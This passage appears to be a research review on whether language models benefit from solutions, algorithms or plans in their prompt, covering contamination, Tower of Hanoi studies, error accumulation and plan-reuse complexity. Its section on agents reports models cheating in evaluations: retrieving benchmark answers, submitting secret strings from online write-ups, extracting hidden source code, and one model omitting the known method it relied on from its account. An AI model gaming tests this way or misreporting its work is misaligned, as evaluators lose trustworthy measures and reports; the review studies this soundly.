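The argument is much weaker for high scores, partly because a model can fall short of a solution and still gain from it. GPT-5 Pro probably gained this way from the student's code, and a solution leaked into the training data might help a model similarly.

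A worse problem is that the score without help may already include the benefit of a leak. For example, a model might score 40 if it had never seen the test, but 60 after training on leaked solutions. If it still scores 60 with a solution in the prompt, the uplift is zero, and the model appears unable to use solutions even though a third of its score comes from them. The CoDeC results suggest that this could happen, since examples in the prompt help least where the model has trained on the same material. For a model with an unknown training history, a lack of uplift is therefore poor evidence against contamination and might even be a symptom of it.

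Two studies also give direct evidence against the assumption that a prompt helps at least as much as training. In the MuSR experiment, training on 125 problems improved the model's results on problems it hadn't seen, so it must have learned something about the task beyond the individual answers. A single solution in a prompt is a poor substitute for that training. In the Kimi study, training even seems to have overridden the prompt, because the model followed a different rule from the one stated in the edited task.

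Finally, the two situations require the model to do different things. GPT-5 Pro had to improve a program, whereas a contaminated model is asked the test question itself and can get full marks by reciting the stored answer. ERNIE doesn't need to understand a HumanEval solution to get credit for it. A fairer comparison would put the solution in the prompt, ask the test question in its usual form and accept a copy as an answer. With an open model, an experimenter could run this alongside Sun and colleagues' two recipes, using the same solutions and scoring, to find how much training on the solutions it takes to beat having them in the prompt.

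### Agents that copy what they find

There is plenty of evidence that models copy short answers from their context. Most of it comes from agents that were not supposed to have the answers.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent's search turns up material from the test itself. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from HuggingFace, a site where researchers share data. In one transcript, an agent worked out a wrong answer, then found the official one and switched to it.

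Questions with leaked answers might be easier, so the researchers blocked HuggingFace and repeated the same questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the score on the whole exam, although other websites may hold answers too. The results on GPQA were less clear. Agents did no better on questions where they retrieved a copy of the dataset than on other questions, and blocking the site showed an effect for only one of the agents.

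An agent can retrieve a page from the dataset without seeing the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three grades of leak: the search results point to the benchmark, a page contains the question or its source, or a page contains both question and answer. The paper tests Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. The table compares the agent's accuracy when the search only pointed to the benchmark with its accuracy when it also retrieved the answer.

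| Test set | Search pointed to the benchmark | Agent also retrieved the answer | Questions in the second group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 88.0% | 95.7% | 23 |
| MedMCQA | 84.4% | 97.5% | 324 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 94.7% | 96.9% | 32 |
| MedXpertQA | 44.3% | 72.7% | 22 |

On three of these sets, the agent nearly always gave the right answer once it had found it. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the four, it answered only 16 of 22 questions correctly after retrieving a page that an automatic judge took to contain the answer. With so few questions, one or two errors by the judge would noticeably change that rate. Still, this row contradicts the claim in the study's text that accuracy after a leak is over 95% regardless of difficulty.

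Other agents have looked for the solution in less obvious places. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for an agent's access, during a test, to information that it would not have in the realistic setting. In late 2025 it distinguished this from contamination of the training data, because it can happen even when a test is newer than the model. The information may come from a website or from a file that the testers left in the agent's working environment.

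CAISI used a language model to search its old test records for such cases. In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the goal is to obtain a secret string. GPT-5 found three of these strings in solutions that people had posted online, and o3 found one. GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for the prefix that the secret strings share, and submitted the match. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, o3 looked up a later version of the code that already contained the repair in 2 of 498 tasks. The search may have missed others. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded.

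Newer models seem more likely to do this. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models before release, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

In most of these cases the agent needed very little skill to use what it found. The answer was a letter, number or string for the exact question the agent faced, and the agent could submit it unchanged. GPT-5 Pro is from the same family as the GPT-5 that copied the secret strings, so its trouble with the logistics program is very unlikely to be a general inability to take a correct answer from its context.

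### Models that already knew the method

The research group Epoch AI tested some models that had a known solution in their training data and another that had it in its prompt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, in which an agent has to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

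Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. That fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains that came from rerunning the same experiment until the numbers looked better. Fable 5 brought no real improvement.

The researchers then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. They expected this to help more than having memorised some details, but the result still fell short of the original. The paper describes a method in words and formulas, so the model couldn't score by copying it. It had to write the code, run the experiments and decide what to do when they went badly.

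By then, two newer models had come out whose training data probably included the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, although the method is known to work. Its own main idea contributed little to its score. GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of all, though it too fell short of the paper's result. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the code it was given for that name.

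These runs don't show whether a solution helps more in the prompt or in the training data, because the paper was in the prompt for some models and in the training data for others. They do provide a counterexample to the argument from failure in context. Although Astra knew the method and failed to match it, Owen and Bye believe that memorisation accounts for most of Astra's score.

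## Can a model carry out an algorithm it has been given?

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models failed on puzzles of about the same size whether or not the prompt contained a complete algorithm for solving them. Following a given algorithm should be much easier than the task in Epoch AI's experiment, because the model only has to write out the moves, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to turn the description of a method into code and then run experiments with it.

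### The Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first peg and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short algorithm solves the puzzle. To move $N$ disks, the player moves the top $N-1$ to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other $N-1$ on top of it. The player moves the $N-1$ disks by the same procedure, and so on down to a single disk. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $N$ disks need $2^N - 1$ moves. Three disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023.

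Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of effort. For comparison, they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and DeepSeek-V3. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, all without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal move counted as failure, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

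Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle nearly every time. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and solved none of the puzzles that were slightly larger. The researchers then added the algorithm to the prompt as pseudocode, a description written in the style of a program. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same size.

Pseudocode didn't help models with Checker Jumping either. In this puzzle, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand in a row on either side of one empty space and have to change sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, and models were already failing at $n = 4$, which takes only 24.

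An algorithm that solves every instance would score 100%, so the share recovered was about zero in both puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had expected better results, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps.

### Did the models run out of room?

Many readers suspected that the models had simply reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the final list of moves has the following length:

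| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 disks. It might also rule out 12, because the prompt required complete lists of moves in the model's reasoning, and writing the list twice would take about 82,000 tokens. But a 10-disk list uses only a sixth of the limit, and the models were already failing with fewer disks.

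The position of the errors also counts against this explanation. A model that runs out of room should list correct moves until it stops, but the first illegal move usually came at around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and within about the first 100 moves with 10 disks. The result stayed the same when Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks in a revised version of the study.

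The ten-token figure comes from the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen had the idea and ran the experiments, but he credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and says Claude would have been first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen intended the comment as a joke, knew it was full of errors, and was surprised when people took it seriously.

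One of those errors affected the main argument. The first version assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list at every step, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. In that case, 64,000 tokens would be enough for only 6 or 7 disks, which matches the observed collapse. The current version corrects this to 12 or 13 disks and concedes that the models fail well before that. It argues instead that they choose to stop early, and cites an output stating that the model would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Models do sometimes stop early, but that doesn't explain an illegal move at position 40.

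Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) later repeated the uncorrected estimate in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* and derived a limit of 7 or 8 disks from it, although their own models never reached a limit of 30,000 tokens.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached, and ran ten trials for each size from 3 to 10 disks. The model still had trouble at around 8 disks, even though each answer was short.

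This rules out the output limit as the whole cause, but it doesn't show that the model failed to understand the puzzle. Splitting the list doesn't reduce the number of moves that can go wrong. If each request covers 5 moves and succeeds 98% of the time, there is only a 36% chance that all 51 requests for an 8-disk puzzle succeed. Splitting long puzzles into single steps can work far better with a more careful design.

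Lawsen was right about another puzzle in the Apple study, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later removed them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. A long solution therefore isn't enough to make a model fail when the moves follow an easy pattern.

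### Did the algorithm contain anything new?

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. He ran few trials and gives no exact figures, but the result is easy to believe because the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise.

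For the same reason, it is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could simply recite the program. But it does undermine the original comparison. If a model can already write the algorithm from memory, adding it to the prompt gives the model nothing new, so we should expect no improvement. The test then mainly measures whether the model can execute the algorithm. The prompt also said only that the model *could* use the pseudocode as a scratchpad, so a model was free to ignore it.

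Shojaee and colleagues accept that the Tower of Hanoi is very well known, and they added Checker Jumping as a less familiar case. This does not resolve the problem, because the two puzzles come with different kinds of pseudocode. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode specifies each move, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search that tries each possible move, continues from there, and goes back if it leads nowhere. A model that follows it still has to discover which moves lead to dead ends, which is most of the difficulty of the puzzle.

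Checker Jumping can be solved with a short rule instead of a search. In any position, each colour has at most one legal move, so the solver only needs to know which colour moves next. With three checkers a side, the colours alternate, making 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 moves in successive turns, 15 in total. With $n$ checkers a side, the number of moves per turn rises by one each turn to $n$, stays there for three turns and falls back to 1. An experimenter could supply this rule in one group of trials and the backtracking search in another. If the rule helped and the search didn't, the original result would reflect the kind of algorithm supplied rather than an inability to follow one.

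### Small errors over many moves

A model can know an algorithm perfectly and still fail, because one slip spoils the whole run. If each move is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run of $T$ moves is $p^T$. For ten disks,

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.9999^{1023} \approx 0.90.$$

A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves therefore fails most 10-disk puzzles, while one that makes one per ten thousand solves nine out of ten. The models in the Apple study were much less accurate than either. If half the runs on a large puzzle go wrong by move 100, accuracy per move is about 99.3%, and the chance of solving a 10-disk puzzle is about one in 1,200.

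This explains how accuracy can fall to zero without a sudden loss of understanding. It also explains why giving a model the algorithm might not help, since a model that knows the rule won't necessarily make fewer mistakes when applying it.

Models usually choose each token with some randomness, which could cause slips. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. It solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with random sampling. So the errors don't come from random sampling, and at some point the model must assign the highest probability to a wrong token.

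A constant error rate doesn't fit the detailed results well, though. At 99.3% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 31 moves of the 5-disk puzzle only about 81% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. More puzzlingly, Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks.

With a constant error rate, the number of disks shouldn't affect where the first error occurs. The result is even stranger because the shortest solution for 12 disks starts by moving the top 10 to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the 10-disk solution. Claude made an error within the first 50 moves, yet it could continue the same sequence for twice as long when the prompt described a smaller puzzle.

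Some of this gap could be due to chance. With a constant error rate, the standard deviation of the first error's position is about equal to its mean. If both figures are averages over 25 runs, each has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, and they differ by a little over two standard errors, which is not overwhelming evidence for one comparison picked out of many. Another possible cause is that the models wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became very large, so Claude may have worked out less of the 12-disk solution before answering, though the drop was smaller for Claude than for o3-mini.

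### A formula for accumulated errors

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a more detailed account of how small errors lead to failure. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, use a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier tokens when they compute the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that these weights are always slightly wrong, so irrelevant tokens have some influence. This error grows with the length of the task, and once it passes a threshold, the model produces a wrong token.

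They assume that the error has a normal distribution in each of $q$ directions, where $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For a task of length $c$, this gives the accuracy

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

where $r$ measures the noise, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The same formula is easier to read as a probability. It is the chance that the squares of $q$ independent standard normal variables add up to less than $q/(rc^2)$. A longer task lowers this bound, so a smaller error is enough to cause a mistake.

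To test the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first $c$ moves of a 10-disk puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order, so a model couldn't recite a memorised list. The prompt contained an algorithm that gives each move directly, without recursion. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. A second rule gives the peg it moves to.

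Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew. According to the fitted values, it drops to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37 for DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro ($r = 7.5 \times 10^{-5}$, $q = 3$) with the curve for a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves requested | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
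| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 55% | 20% |
| 1,023 | 5% | 0.2% |

The formula predicts nearly perfect accuracy up to a certain length and then a steep fall, which looks like the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues described. Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant error rate fitted their data poorly. They tested eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and the formula worked well in nearly all of them. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked when the prompt prescribed a particular method. They suspect that without that instruction the model switches methods depending on the length of the numbers.

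Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that the models fail because noise accumulates, not because their reasoning breaks down. The fit is limited evidence for this, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many gradual declines, and a version in which the error grows more slowly with length fitted equally well. They also didn't look for the supposed attention errors inside a model. Their Tower of Hanoi experiment always used 10 disks, so it doesn't explain why Claude failed earlier with 12.

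DeepSeek-R1's result suggests that familiarity also matters. On the ordinary 8-disk puzzle in the Apple study, it got all 255 moves right in 18.2% of attempts. With shuffled labels and the binary algorithm, its chance of writing 255 correct moves was only about 0.2%, as estimated from the fitted curve. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ in several ways, but the models in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests also did worse when the names of objects and actions were unfamiliar. A model may do better on a problem it has seen many times, even if it is less well specified, than on an unfamiliar one that comes with a correct algorithm.

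A supplied algorithm helped in some of their other tasks. For addition, one prompt asked only for the sum, while another told the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up and carry, writing down every intermediate result. With the algorithm, the fitted length at which accuracy drops to 50% rose from about 20 digits to 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from about 19 to 36 for DeepSeek-R1. These models surely knew how to add, so the benefit probably came from having to write out the steps in a convenient form.

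The choice of algorithm made an even bigger difference in multiplication. With the usual method of adding up partial products, Gemini 2.5 Flash could multiply 7,869 by a number of about 8 digits before its accuracy dropped to 50%. When Raju and Netrapalli had it treat the numbers as polynomials, which labelled each digit with its place, it reached about 17 digits and did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the usual method. The Apple study tested only one algorithm per puzzle, and a version that keeps better track of the disks might well have raised the models' scores.

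### Long runs of trivial steps

In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to find its place in a recursion, remember where the disks are and format the moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that is almost entirely repetition. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. The model then receives words from the dictionary and keeps a running total of their numbers. It needs no other knowledge and no plan of its own, because the dictionary supplies the numbers and the list of words determines which ones to add.

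Sinha and colleagues start from the constant error rate and turn it around to ask how long a task a model can complete. With accuracy $p$ per step, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of successfully completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, increases that length tenfold, to about 693 steps.

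In the first test, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights received one word per turn and were told to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a conversation full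 of wrong sums.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first illegal move in a Tower of Hanoi answer, because every move before it is legal. Errors in the model's reasoning before the answer might still contribute. Self-conditioning also disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 hardly changed even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one answer. Without it, models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers. The table below shows the longest lists that models could sum with at least 80% accuracy when they used reasoning. The last two columns assume a constant error rate and apply the same accuracy to a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi.

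| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step | Implied success on 1,023 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% | 90% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% | 59% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 15% |

These figures show how quickly a limit on execution can rise. The Apple study's models dated from early 2025 or before, and GPT-5, released that August, could carry out more than two thousand simple steps in one answer. The figures don't predict the models' Tower of Hanoi scores, because a model can add up sections of a list separately, whereas each disk move depends on the one before.

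### Correct plans for questions about tables

Most practical plans have fewer steps than these puzzles, but the steps are more varied. *SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 371 questions about tables from scientific papers, each with a correct plan. A question might ask which language is hardest for a certain speech model, and for which other models a different language is hardest. The plan is to select certain rows, average the scores for each language, find the lowest average, and repeat this for the other models. Plans have about ten instructions on average and 27 at most.

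The researchers tested four open models in three conditions. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it wrote its own plan and then carried it out in a fresh context. In the third, it received the correct plan and carried it out with the same prompt as in the second.

| Model | Direct answer | Own plan | Correct plan | Uplift over direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.3% | 23.2% | 27.5% | +6.2 |
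| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | 45.8% | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | 45.3% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | 49.1% | −0.2 |

Perfect execution of the plans would score 100%, so the share recovered is about 8% for the first model, 7% for the second and practically zero for the other two. Out of 371 questions, the third model's score rose by two and the fourth's fell by one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is execution. They also describe a "compliance cost", in which a rigid plan disrupts the way a general-purpose model would otherwise solve an easy question.

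The middle column supports a more favourable reading. The models scored between 4.3 and 10.5 points higher with the correct plans than with their own, so they clearly made some use of the correct plans. But the three general-purpose models had scored between 5.4 and 10 points lower with their own plans than when answering directly, so most of their gain only made up for that loss. Part of the loss must come from writing bad plans and then following them, but working from a plan may itself also lower scores. An experimenter could isolate that effect by adding the correct plan to the direct prompt as an optional hint.

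It is also unclear whether stronger models have the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 73.6% without a plan, was not among the models given plans. Wang and colleagues examined 98 wrong answers from the model and found that its first serious mistake was misunderstanding the question in 73% of them and a calculation error in 17%. A correct plan should prevent many of these misunderstandings, so DeepSeek-V3.2 might gain far more from one than the four weaker models did.

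### When a model only has to choose a legal move

In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a three-by-three grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No solvable position needs more than 31 moves, so output length isn't an issue. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B without tools on 50 random positions.

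One prompt used three examples to demonstrate an algorithm, a simple search guided by how far the tiles are from their places. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles with this prompt, compared with 22% with examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning and about 8% with only the rules. The supplied algorithm clearly helped on a task where the model had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the algorithm than without it, but both solved very few puzzles, and Gemini's drop from one puzzle to none means little.

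Many failures came from illegal moves, so Schepanowski and Ling next gave the model a list of all legal moves at every turn, along with the current board and the previous move, and the model chose one. No model solved any puzzle within the 50-move limit. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually kept making legal moves until it reached the limit.

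The set-up made planning harder, though Schepanowski and Ling see this result as evidence of weak planning. The model was given a list of legal moves with no indication of which were useful. Each turn was also a separate request, so the model lost any plan it had made on the previous turn. It could see its last move and avoid undoing it, but it couldn't tell whether a new move would return it to a position from several moves earlier. Solving the 8-puzzle often requires moving a tile out of its place temporarily, and a model that starts afresh on every turn is likely to move it straight back. This probably explains much of GPT-5-Thinking's fall from 30% to zero.

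Models can go round in loops even when they can see their earlier moves. In Su and colleagues' version of the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 moved one disk at a time and could see all their previous moves, while software kept track of the position and blocked illegal moves. They still failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often went round in circles. With 8 disks, a model that returned to an earlier position continued as it had before about 40% of the time. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures may not hold up. Neither model had an algorithm in its prompt, and an obvious next step would be to add a rule that gives the next move from the current position.

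## Is adapting a known solution easier than solving the problem afresh?

The Tower of Hanoi algorithm works for any number of disks, but many solutions someone might put in a prompt, such as last week's delivery route, fit only one instance of a problem. Well before language models existed, theorists studied how much such a solution helps with a slightly different instance, and their results apply to any solver.

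### When the instance hasn't changed

If the instance is the same, the solver only has to copy the solution. It can also check a plan before using it by applying the actions in order. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) defines each action by the conditions it requires and those it changes, so checking the six-step blocks plan takes six updates and one comparison with the goal, but no search.

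Optimality is much harder to check than validity. A solver can quickly confirm that a route visits every city and add up its length, but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that no shorter route exists. Anyone who supplies an optimal route in a prompt should therefore say that it is optimal, because the model may have no practical way to check.

Copying also works when two instances differ only in the names of their objects, because a one-to-one renaming that turns the old start and goal into the new ones also turns the old plan into a valid new plan. When the instances match only partly, the solver has to find the renaming that matches the most goals. Nebel and Koehler prove that this is NP-hard, even in Blocksworld when the goal has several stacks. When the goal is a single stack, finding the renaming is easy because the solver only has to line up the two stacks in order.

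### What NP-hard means

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a solver can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One example is whether some round trip through 50 given cities is shorter than 3,000 km; the evidence is the trip itself. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

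The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that either this problem and tens of thousands of others all have fast algorithms, or none of them do. He believes that none do, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP, but it remains unproved.

An NP-hard problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic NP-hard problem, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, which is less than exponential but far more than any fixed power of $n$.

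NP-hardness also concerns the worst instances as they get larger, and Fortnow points out that existing programs might work perfectly well on the instances people care about. The same limits apply to a language model if the length of its reasoning grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. Its total computation then also grows only as a fixed power of that size, so the model is a fast algorithm in this sense.

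### Adding one goal to a plan

Planning in general is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder, partly because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Nebel and Koehler proved that already having a plan for nearly the same goals is not guaranteed to make planning easier, even if only one goal differs and the solver can change the old plan freely.

The proof builds a whole plan out of small adaptations. Suppose there were a fast way to adapt any plan to one extra goal. A solver could start with no goals and an empty plan, then add the goals one at a time, adapting the plan each time. A problem with 20 goals would take 20 adaptations. Fast adaptation would therefore give a fast planner, so adaptation must be hard wherever planning is hard.

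Adaptation could still be easy most of the time. If the whole problem is hard, at least one of the 20 adaptations must be hard, but the other 19 could be trivial.

The blocks example shows how much the particular change matters. Block A starts on B, with C on the table, and the goals are C on B and A on C. A solver that puts C on B first needs four actions, and can then put A on C by adding two more to the end of the plan. A solver that puts A on C first needs only two actions, but A is then on top of C, which has to move next. Continuing from there gives a plan of eight actions instead of six.

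### Why keeping the old plan can be harder

A natural way to adapt a plan is to keep as much of it as possible, which Nebel and Koehler call conservative modification. They prove that this can be harder than planning from scratch. For some problems, a fast algorithm can find a new plan, but finding one that keeps a required number of the old steps is NP-hard, even when only one goal has changed.

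Their construction can be described with tokens. The solver starts with a "true" token and a "false" token for each of several variables. In the old plan, the solver throws away every token and then opens a gate. This plan has one more step than there are variables. The new task is to open the gate, show at least one token for each variable, and satisfy a list of rules. To satisfy a rule such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false", the solver must show the "true" token for $x$ or the "false" token for $y$.

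Planning afresh is trivial because the solver can keep all the tokens and use whichever ones the rules require. A conservative solver has to keep most of the old plan, and for each variable the limit allows it to remove only one step that throws away a token. This leaves one token per variable, so the solver must set each variable to true or false such that all the rules are satisfied at once. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

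With two variables and two rules, the old plan has seven steps. The fresh plan also has seven and reuses three of the old ones. The conservative plan, which is harder to find, reuses five of the old steps but has nine in total.

Adapting a plan is harder than making one only under the conservative requirement and only for some planning problems, although people sometimes cite this work without those qualifications. When planning is already NP-complete or PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), the requirement doesn't move the problem into a harder class. Nebel and Koehler recommend conservative modification only where the changes themselves cause problems, for example because people have already made commitments based on the old plan. Similarly, asking a model to change a supplied plan as little as possible may set a harder problem than offering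 the plan as optional help.

### Average cases

These are worst-case results, and old plans may still save a lot of work on typical problems. Nebel and Koehler cite an analysis by Tom Bylander which found that modifying a plan for a similar instance is, in a sense, more efficient on average. They doubt its assumptions, because the number of available actions has to be exponential in the average number of conditions per action. In manufacturing, engineers write production plans by modifying the plans for similar products. This works well because similar designs need similar plans.

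Nebel and Koehler's own experiments had mixed results. They had a planner called SPA plan how to build a stack of eight blocks, starting from stored plans for stacks of various sizes. When all the blocks began on the table in both the old and the new problem, reuse never took longer than planning afresh. When some blocks began on top of others, the time saved became unpredictable, and in some cases modifying the old plan took more than five times as long as making a new one. They ran SPA without the special rules for Blocksworld that make it much faster.

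With a second planner, MRL, reusing a plan always took longer than planning from scratch in Blocksworld but saved time on tasks involving email. Modifying a plan took about the same effort in both. The difference came from matching the old objects to the new ones, which is slow when all the objects are interchangeable blocks and quicker when some are messages and others are mailboxes.

### Adding a city to an optimal tour

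For optimisation problems, researchers call the same question reoptimisation. The solver gets an optimal or nearly optimal solution to one instance and must find a good solution to a slightly changed instance. *Reoptimization of Parameterized Problems* (2018) gives the example of a timetable that took a lot of effort to compute and then needs a small change. The old solution seems as if it should be very helpful.

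*Reoptimizing the traveling salesman problem* (Archetti, Bertazzi and Speranza, 2003) proves that even when an optimal tour is known, finding the new optimal tour after adding or removing one city is NP-hard. For adding a city, the reason is much the same as in planning. Three cities have only one possible tour, so a fast method for adding a city optimally could be used to build an optimal tour of 1,000 cities in 997 additions.

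A simple rule gives an approximate answer. Cheapest insertion leaves the old tour as it is except for one leg, which it replaces with a detour through the new city $k$. It chooses the leg where the detour adds the least distance:

$$\min_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tour}} \; d(i,k) + d(k,j) - d(i,j),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between cities $i$ and $j$. The rule needs one calculation for each leg of the old tour.

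Adapting a known solution can miss the optimum with only five cities. Suppose the distances between A, B, C, D and a new city E are as follows.

| Pairs of cities | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A, B–D, A–E, C–E | 1 |
| A–C, B–E, D–E | 2 |

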